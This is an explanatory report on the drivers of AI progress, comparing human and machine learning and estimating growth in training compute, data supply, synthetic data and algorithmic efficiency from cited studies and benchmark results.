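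People pass on what they know by putting it into words, which the listener then has to take in. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits a second, day and night for 100 years, would acquire less than four gigabytes. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 100 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and a data centre can copy it in under a minute. A gigabyte of parameters may not be as useful as a gigabyte of human memory, but machines can transfer information far faster than people can.

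The advantage shrinks once copies diverge. If two copies train separately on different jobs, averaging their parameters afterwards can spoil both skills. Bostrom makes the related point that minds can exchange memories as files only if they store them in a common format. Identical copies also share the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may all make the same mistake, whereas a thousand people would probably make different ones.

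### How many researchers would the copies replace?

Chan and colleagues estimate how large a workforce one company could run if its models became as good as expert AI researchers. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In Wijk and colleagues' tests, models produced about 5×10^5 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues take as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives

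10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5×10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2×10^7 researchers,

or 20 million. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction in the number of tokens per researcher-day, which makes the range 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers today.

Epoch AI developed the method for workers in general. It converted 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025 into an equivalent number of workers in two ways. One used the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI puts at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day. The other used the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks. Combining the two gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older approach, which divides a company's compute by that of a human brain, gives a much smaller number.

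| Method | What counts as one worker-day | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, central estimate | 500,000 tokens | 20 million |
| Epoch AI, speed of human thought | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, software tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Brain compute | 10^15 operations a second, all day | about 100,000 |

Carlsmith's full range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, would yield anywhere from about 1,000 to 10 million workers, so the last row is less of a contradiction than it seems.

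All of these figures depend on assumptions. Today's models can't do everything an expert researcher does, so the 20 million researchers don't exist yet. Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level models will cost no more to run than current ones. If such models needed 50 million tokens for a day's work, a hundred times the central assumption, the workforce would be 200,000. The calculation also assigns all the compute for running models to research, although OpenAI uses much of it to serve customers.

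A token count also doesn't measure quality. Wijk and colleagues' agents did slightly worse than the experts over eight hours, so counting their output as a full researcher-day overstates their work. Still, even 200,000 expert researchers would be many times the staff of any AI company. The estimate supports the view that copying agents could greatly expand the research workforce. We can't tell from it how much faster research would go, because extra copies don't speed up steps that must be done in sequence.

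### How much experience does learning take?

People's clearest advantage is sample efficiency, which means they learn more from each example. By age 20, a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words, according to Xie and Alanwar. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words. That is about 110,000 times as many words as a person who has heard 100 million.

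Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. At that pace, reading 11.25 trillion words would take about 90,000 years without a break. Someone who read for eight hours a day would need 270,000 years, nearly as long as our species has existed. A company can train a model on that much text in a few months. Machines therefore learn far more per hour than people do, but they need far more text to learn the same amount.

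Part of the difference arises because the models learn more. No 20-year-old knows all the law, medicine and programming languages that a model picks up from its 15 trillion tokens. The annual BabyLM contest removes this complication by limiting entrants to 100 million words or fewer, about what a child hears, and testing mainly how well their models handle language. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, report that the winning models outperformed some trained on trillions of words, so much of grammar, at least, can be learned without enormous datasets.

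The small models had another advantage over children, though, because they could go through the same text many times. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) found in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that entries that used more training compute generally did better, so computation made up for some of the missing data. In 2025, the organizers limited entrants to ten passes through the text. The 2024 round also included a contest for models that learn from images as well as words, as children do, and none of its entries beat the organizers' baseline models.

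In *Bridging the Data Gap Between Children and Large Language Models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank estimates that language models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children do. He suggests that children may need less because they start with some concepts, connect words with what they see and do, and learn through conversation.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that the gap disappears if we count what children see. By LeCun's estimate, which Xie and Alanwar quote, a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, 50 times as much as the text in the largest training sets. But most of those bytes are redundant, since one moment looks much like the next. Blind people also learn language without any of this data, and Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that blind people's ideas of the shape, texture and size of animals largely agree with those of sighted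 people. Sight may help, but children clearly don't need it to learn from a small amount of language.

### Did evolution train the brain in advance?

Another reply to the sample-efficiency argument is that a child doesn't start from nothing. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and a fair count of the data a child learns from would include its ancestors' experience. On this view, a newborn resembles a model that has already finished most of its training.

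The size of the genome limits how far the comparison can go. Zheng and Meister calculate that the human genome holds at most 0.8 gigabytes, even if every part of it independently shaped the brain. Recording the strength of every synapse would take about 50,000 gigabytes. The genome could therefore hold a good plan for the network, good rules for learning and a set of instincts, but not a trained network that can be copied like a model's parameters. That inheritance resembles the decades of human research into how to design and train AI models more than it resembles the 15 trillion tokens.

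Evolution also can't have prepared people specifically for very recent skills. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, yet children learn to read by adapting parts of the brain that evolved for vision. Whatever evolution provided must be general enough to make new skills easy to learn. People have this advantage regardless of its origin, which suggests comparing an adult with a fully trained model on a task new to both.

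### ARC-AGI

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", taking into account what the learner already knew, how much experience it had and how difficult it was to generalize. He argues that skill alone isn't enough to show intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled at any one task with enough training data. A chess program that has practised on millions of games may play brilliantly without being any quicker to learn another game.

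Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this efficiency. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People could solve every game. R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. These are recent results from ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests:

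| Model (November 2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

The last row suggests that a model can be very good at finding rules in a fixed set of examples and still fail when it has to explore. Success at exploring depends heavily on the harness, the software that manages what a model remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model choose what notes to carry forward. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. The first run cost $26,000 and the second cost $19,000.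 NVIDIA (2026) raised the score of another model, Claude Opus 5, from 30% to 100% by building a more elaborate agent system around it.

Astra also learned the games efficiently. In one run, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, and about half as many per level on average, R&D World reports. Machines have generally needed far more practice than people, but that no longer holds for a trained model learning a small game. Chollet's definition, however, also counts earlier experience, and Astra had trained on a vast amount of data before playing the games.

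The cost of solving the puzzles is also falling. ARC Prize runs a contest for programs that work offline, with a budget of $50 of compute for 120 puzzles (*ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*). The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

### Learning after training

Running a language model does not change its parameters, so whatever it works out during a game is usually lost when the session ends. Continual learning, the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skills from experience without losing old ones, is one of the largest remaining differences between people and language models.

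A model that keeps training on only new experiences can lose skills it learned earlier. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to other numbers, then trained it to add two. It quickly lost the ability to add one, because both skills depended on the same parameters and the changes that improved the second skill damaged the first. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, but then every update takes more computation.

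Researchers have found ways to reduce this forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that models forget less when they learn a new task by reinforcement learning than by imitating worked examples, because reinforcement learning changes their behaviour less. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz and colleagues, 2025) proposed a model with parts that update at different speeds, so that some can absorb new information while others preserve what the model has already learned.

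The agents that did well on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 used the simpler method of keeping a record and feeding it back to the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that let GPT-5.6 retain its earlier reasoning and condense its history when it grew too long. With both enabled, GPT-5.6 completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness. An agent can also save such notes for later sessions, and other copies can read them within seconds. But notes work better for facts and procedures than for judgment that people develop through practice and can't fully put into words.

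Developers can also build the lessons of experience into the next version of a model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 in November. Learning from mistakes only once every two months would be slow for a person, but when a model learns something this way, every copy of the new version has learned it.

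## How fast are computing power and training data growing?

Developers usually train each new version of a model with more compute and more data than the last. Both inputs are easier to measure than the model's ability, and both have grown exponentially for more than a decade. They also have limits, because chips cost money and need electricity, and people have written a limited amount of text.

### Estimating training compute

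For most language models, the estimate needs only two numbers. When a model processes a token in training, each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations as the model makes its prediction, and in about four more as the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, use the standard formula that follows from this, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

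training compute = 6 × N × D

Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.6×10^25 operations. A single H100 chip would need more than 1,100 years to perform that many operations.

Companies often keep a model's parameter count (N) and the amount of its training data (D) secret. Researchers can then estimate the number of operations used in training by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the length of the training run and the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2×10^25 operations and Google's Gemini Ultra, also from 2023, at about 5×10^25.

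### The trend since 2010

Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Among the ten largest models at any time, growth slowed around 2018 to about 4.2-fold a year. Training compute for language models grew more than ninefold a year while they caught up with the largest systems in other fields, then about fivefold a year from 2020. Epoch AI found no robust evidence that growth was faster than exponential, though the data could not rule out some acceleration.

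Individual models fit this trend. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3×10^23 operations to train. If training compute had then grown fourfold a year, it would have reached 10^25 operations by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. At fivefold growth, it would have reached 3×10^25. The estimate for GPT-4 lies between the two. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, a 4.3-fold increase a year since GPT-3.

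Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. But Epoch AI has little data on closed models released since early 2025, and the best models by then were no longer those trained with the most compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have led to 56 times as much by the end of that period.

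Until 2024, a typical language model used about 100 times as much compute to learn from text as it did in all later training. Developers then learned to use far more reinforcement learning effectively. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that this let them reach the same performance with a tenth of the compute for the text stage. If a model cost $200 million to train on text and $2 million in later training, the new methods could produce an equally good one for about $22 million.

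The compute used for reinforcement learning could grow perhaps tenfold every four months while it was a small part of total training compute. Once it makes up most of the total, tripling it means nearly tripling the total. Epoch AI therefore expected total training compute to return to its earlier trend, and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5.

The final training run also accounts for only part of a company's research spending. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, although GPT-5 probably took less compute than its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies were using much of their compute to test training methods before committing to very large runs. Grok 4 was trained on more text than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it much better than smaller rivals.

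### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Epoch AI split the growth since 2018 into three factors:

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 40% |
| Length of the training run | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 27% |

These factors multiply to 3.6, a little less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack data on one factor or another.

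Compute also equals spending multiplied by calculation per dollar. In Epoch AI's November figures, the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year and the performance of AI chips per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these give growth of 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate, so about three-quarters of the growth comes from higher spending. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) had earlier estimated, in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, that costs had grown only 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

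Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because starting earlier to meet a fixed deadline gives a run more time but means beginning with older chips and methods. If better technology multiplies the value of a day's training by e^g each year, a run of T years achieves an amount proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithmic efficiency triples and hardware gives 1.35 times as much calculation per dollar. That makes g about 1.4 and the best length 8.6 months. At the recent rate of lengthening, the longest runs would reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI finds that runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, so if they stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold.

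### Chips sold and agents run

The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI puts growth in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, at about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

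The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than these sales suggest. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it had risen 4.6-fold in a year, while the arithmetic capacity of the same chips had risen 2.6-fold. An agent writes one token at a time, and for each token the system has to fetch the model's parameters from memory and pass results between chips. A chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory therefore sits idle much of the time. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes the index behind the estimate, which also counts memory and communication between chips, both of which have improved quickly in new hardware.

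Agent capacity is the more relevant number for the claim that AI will multiply the research workforce. If a model needs a fixed number of tokens to do a day's work, 4.6 times the capacity means 4.6 times as many artificial workers, even if the model doesn't improve.

### Five years of growth

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the range that Epoch AI recommends for the long trend, it doubles every five and a half months and multiplies by about 1,850 over five years. The number of human researchers grows far more slowly. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold, which is less than 7% a year. Compute would grow 100-fold in about three years.

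| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5-fold | 1,850-fold |
| Computing power of chips sold | 2.5-fold | 98-fold |
| Staff of OpenAI | 1.6-fold | 10-fold |
| Researchers in the United States | 1.07-fold | 1.4-fold |

If training methods stayed the same, the 1,850-fold increase in compute in the first row would make a model's time horizon about 30 times as long, not 1,850 times, based on an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They compared larger and smaller models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and found that the time horizon rose roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.45, so ten times the compute made it about 2.8 times as long. Better algorithms would add to these gains. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider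 two families decisive evidence, and the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

### Money, power and chip supply

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their computing power faster than the world total because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the two companies used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they held 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the total.

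The total supply of computing power can keep growing fourfold a year only if spending grows 2.7-fold a year, because chips improve 1.49-fold a year per dollar. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output and the equivalent of 3% of American GDP. At the required rate, $1 trillion in 2027 would have to become about $19 trillion in 2030, around a sixth of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that growth on this scale would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

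Financing was already becoming harder in 2026. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find investors.

Electricity also limits the growth of computing power. Epoch AI finds that the power each chip draws rises only a few percent a year, so demand for power grows mainly with the number of chips. The capacity of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Another five years of tripling would bring it to about 460 gigawatts, close to the average electricity consumption of the entire United States. Construction is less of an obstacle, since companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two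 years. The largest data centre operating, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Chip production depends on several industries, any of which can hold back the rest. According to Epoch AI, the shortages in 2025 were in high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process of joining processors and memory into one unit, while the supply of processors was sufficient.

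Compute growth is more likely to slow than to stop. A company that spent the same amount every year would still add chips, and each year's chips would be better than the last. Whitfill and colleagues modeled how a slowdown would affect AI progress. In their model, a time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency improves at a rate that depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. Slower compute growth therefore slows progress both by making training runs smaller than they would otherwise be and by delaying the discovery of better methods. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that rate, so halving compute growth also halves the growth of time horizons.

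They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the earlier trend suggested. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

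The result depends on the assumption that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits the discovery of better methods. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out an acceleration driven by AI researchers working with a fixed amount of compute. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little, since halving compute growth still reduces time-horizon growth by about 45%. The forecast also started from time horizons that doubled every seven months, and they have since grown faster without any known jump in compute growth. This makes the forecast's dates obsolete and suggests that time-horizon growth is not strictly proportional to compute growth.

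### How much human text is there?

More compute is of limited use without more data. Experiments at DeepMind in 2022 found that, for a given amount of compute, a model performs best when it trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. Combined with the formula for training compute, C = 6ND, this gives

D = √(20C/6)

so the ideal dataset grows with the square root of compute. When compute grows fivefold, the dataset should grow about 2.2-fold. In practice, datasets for language models grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024.

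Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared this demand with the supply of public text written by people. They started from the size of Google's index, which they estimated at 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues used a range of values for each quantity, which gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then adjusted for text quality and repeated training. Filtering experiments suggested that only 10 to 40% of web text is useful for training once duplicates are removed. But a model can train on good text several times, which they treated as equivalent to having up to five times as much data. These adjustments gave an effective stock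 of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

By the formula above, a training run of 5×10^28 operations would need about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the whole stock. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to reach that scale in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Their forecast still looks reasonable for compute, because a run 100 times the size of Grok 4's would arrive in mid-2028 at fivefold growth a year.

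The date depends on how developers design their models. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so companies often train them on more text than the formula recommends. If they used five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, the text would run out a year earlier.

The study's 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, but its estimate of the stock was too low. It assumed that about half of good training text was books, papers and similar sources. Later experiments found that carefully filtered web pages could work better, which raised the estimate fivefold. Other experiments found that training on the same text repeatedly did less harm than researchers had thought, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Together, these changes moved the predicted date back four years, so the current date could also move if developers find more uses for the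 text they have.

Other sources of human data would help less. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private messages and closed social networks hold about as much text as the high estimate for the indexed web, but using it would violate people's privacy and delay a shortage by only about a year and a half. They consider all the images and video on the web, equivalent to perhaps 1,650 trillion tokens before any filtering, too little to prevent one. Paying people to write is slower still. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

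### Getting more from the same text

A developer who runs out of text can still train a larger model on the same dataset. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could bring gains equivalent to up to a 100-fold increase in compute, or about three years of growth in compute at the recent pace. Beyond that point, making the model larger would barely improve it. Repeating the text also has diminishing returns, which *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) measures by converting each repeated token into an equivalent amount of new text.

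Training on synthetic data, which is text written by a model, can work better than repeating the same human text. Roberts and colleagues tested a simple kind, in which a model rewrites a human document as a tutorial, a table, a list of questions and answers or a piece of mathematics. They used only 5 billion tokens of web text, and a model with 3 billion parameters trained on this text alone got worse after three passes. Another model of the same size, trained on the same tokens, then rewrote the documents. New models trained on a mixture of originals and rewrites did better than models trained on the originals alone, at every size they tried.

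Rewriting cannot add facts that neither the document nor the rewriting model contains, so the new models must have learned more from the same information. The rewriting model uses about two operations per parameter to read each token and two more to write one, in addition to the six needed to train on it. When the rewriting model and the model being trained are the same size, each rewritten token takes about two-thirds more compute than an ordinary one.

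A model can also surpass the one that wrote some of its training data. In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues trained a new model on text that was 32% rewrites by SmolLM2, a small public model. The new model predicted text better than SmolLM2 did on 10 of 16 collections, with a tenth of its training compute. It did worse mainly on computer code and social media. The largest of these experiments used 10^22 operations, one fifty-thousandth of the number used to train Grok 4.

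### Does training on model output ruin models?

Training models repeatedly on the output of earlier models can make them worse, an effect known as model collapse. Villalobos and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Ilia Shumailov and others in which each generation of models was trained on text produced by the previous one, and the output became steadily more uniform and less realistic.

When models train on text written by other models, rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one document out of 10,000, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If the model writes 10,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. In that case, the next model cannot learn the fact if it trains only on those documents, and no later generation can recover it. Common material survives, so the text becomes less varied but keeps its ordinary features.

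This is a serious problem for a developer who discards the human text, but developers have no reason to do that. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing human and synthetic text reduced the damage. Roberts and colleagues' results agree. On general web text, the mixture with 32% rewrites beat both human text alone and rewrites alone. But they tested only one round of rewriting and always started from human documents, so their results can't show what happens after many generations. To limit contamination, they used only web pages collected before 2023, because chatbots had written much less of the web by then.

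### Tasks that can be checked

Synthetic data is most useful when something other than the model can check it. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and games, an automatic checker rejects the model's failed attempts, so the successful ones contain information that the model did not have before. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and its AlphaGeometry learned from synthetic geometry problems without human solutions.

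Roberts and colleagues found a related difference between subjects, even without a checker. For general web text, the best share of rewrites levelled off at about a third. For mathematics and code, it rose to 100%. However, SmolLM2 had trained on better mathematical text and code than the web pages it was rewriting, and its rewrites included some of what it had learned from them, so the result does not show that a model can teach itself these subjects from nothing.

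For longer tasks, developers use training environments, which combine a simulated workplace with a way of scoring the result. An environment for programming might contain a copy of a real project, a request for a new feature, the usual tools and a set of hidden tests. Companies such as Mechanize, which one of Villalobos's co-authors helped to found, build environments for AI developers. A model can keep practising in a good environment as long as it still fails at some of the tasks, but people or models have to design the environment, and a flawed scoring rule rewards the wrong behaviour. Epoch AI suggested in 2025 that the time needed to build environments was one limit on the growth of reinforcement learning.

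The approach is weaker where nobody can check an answer quickly. There is no test for whether an essay or a business strategy is good, and a model that grades such work may share the blind spots of the model that wrote it. Expert demonstrations help only until the model is better than the experts. Chan and colleagues point out that feedback in biology may have to come from slow, noisy or expensive experiments. Villalobos and colleagues likewise think that models will probably have to learn from the real world at some point to surpass human knowledge of it.

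Running out of human text would therefore affect some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues list high-quality data among the things that could slow AI progress, but also cite the argument that most improvements in algorithms let developers do more with the data they have. AI research is among the fields a data shortage would affect least, because an agent can change a training method, run a small test and see within hours whether the result improved. A shortage could slow progress in medicine while AI systems kept getting better at building their successors.

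## How much of AI progress comes from better algorithms?

Developers also improve models by raising algorithmic efficiency. For a fixed level of performance,

algorithmic efficiency = compute needed with the methods of a base year ÷ compute needed with current methods

"Methods" here means everything except the amount of compute, so it includes the design of the network, the training procedure and the choice of training data.

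OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues report that by 2026, better methods had cut the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of about 700. That averages about 2.5-fold a year over seven years, so the training needed halved roughly every nine months.

Early measurements of algorithmic progress came from image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) rebuilt publicly available models and found that by 2019, matching AlexNet, the best image-recognition network of 2012, took 44 times less compute, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

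### Estimating the rate from published models

Rebuilding large language models would be expensive, so researchers mostly use statistics to estimate how much better algorithms have contributed. They record how well each model performs, how much compute its training took and when it came out. They attribute any improvement that compute does not explain to better methods. Economists often measure technological progress similarly, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain.

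Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the first large estimate for language models. They used 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, with scores for how well each one predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error L to its number of parameters N and training tokens D. Then they let both inputs become more effective over time:

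L = a/(N·e^(gt))^α + b/(D·e^(ht))^β

Here t is the publication date in years; a, b, α and β are constants; and g and h are the annual rates at which better methods increase the effective amounts of parameters and data. A model with the same N and D as one from a year earlier performs as if it had e^g times as many parameters and e^h times as many tokens. Training compute is about 6ND, so its effective compute is e^(g+h) times as large. The compute needed to reach a given error therefore halves every ln 2/(g + h) years.

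Fitting the formula to the data gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also tried about 90 variants of the formula. The ten that predicted best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Between 2014 and 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, although no comparison in the data showed a gain as large as 10,000-fold. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. The two gains multiply, so their contributions are compared on a logarithmic scale, where better algorithms account for about 42% of the growth in effective compute. In a second calculation, which estimated how much each factor reduced prediction error on average, algorithms accounted for only 5 to 40% of the improvement.

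### Why later estimates are higher

Later estimates mostly give methods a larger role. The last column of this table assumes that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Compute needed halves every | Methods' share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 example, Cunningham and colleagues | 2.5-fold | 8.9 months | 38% |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 40% |
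| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 45% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 54% |
| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 60% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different parts of the development process. The 2024 study measured text prediction, which reflects only the first stage of training, so it could not detect the later gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI tried to cover the whole process, as did Whitfill and colleagues, who used the figure of 3.5 in their study of a compute slowdown.

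Ho, Denain and colleagues measured performance on benchmarks instead. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b rises as methods improve. To estimate k, they compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation share the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

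This result is very sensitive to k. If extra compute helps only a little, better methods must explain more of the progress. The Llama 2 models alone imply a 4-fold gain a year, and the Llama 3.1 models a 20-fold gain. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their estimates range from 1-fold, which would mean no progress, to 50-fold.

Epoch AI's 10-fold figure is a judgment based on many studies, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The published estimates it reviewed for the first stage of training ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and it found too little public data on later stages to establish a trend. One direct comparison suggests a lower rate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge after training with the same amount of compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4-fold in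 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

All the statistical estimates could share a bias. The 2024 study assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time, but some have better algorithms and data than others, and those developers may also have the most compute. Epoch AI cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that, because of this, the true rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Estimates based on benchmarks may also be too high if developers train models specifically to do well on those tests.

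### Gains that appear only at large scale

If methods improved 22,000-fold, it should be possible to identify the inventions responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained a small model with 3.6 million parameters, swapped individual components for alternatives, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

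| Component | Compute saved by the better version |
|---|---|
| Normalization, which keeps values inside the network in a stable range | 1.87-fold |
| Optimizer, the rule for adjusting the parameters | 1.67-fold |
| Position encoding, which represents the order of the tokens | 1.44-fold |
| Activation function, which transforms values within each layer | 1.17-fold |
| Schedule for the size of the adjustments | less than 1.05-fold |

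None of these changes cut the compute needed by as much as half, and their benefits overlapped. Reverting four components together increased the compute needed by a factor of 1.33, although multiplying their separate effects would give 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to cars: a Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates the importance of each.

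The largest change in the period was the switch from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) to transformers. LSTMs read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the basis of almost all language models, relates the tokens in a passage to one another directly. In these small-scale experiments, the switch and the other changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Estimates from other studies for improvements that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including better datasets, raise the total to a factor of about 76, which still leaves a gap of almost 300-fold.

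They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The part of the error that training can remove fell in proportion to compute^(−0.067) for LSTMs and compute^(−0.093) for transformers. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), and the transformer's advantage grows as

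C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

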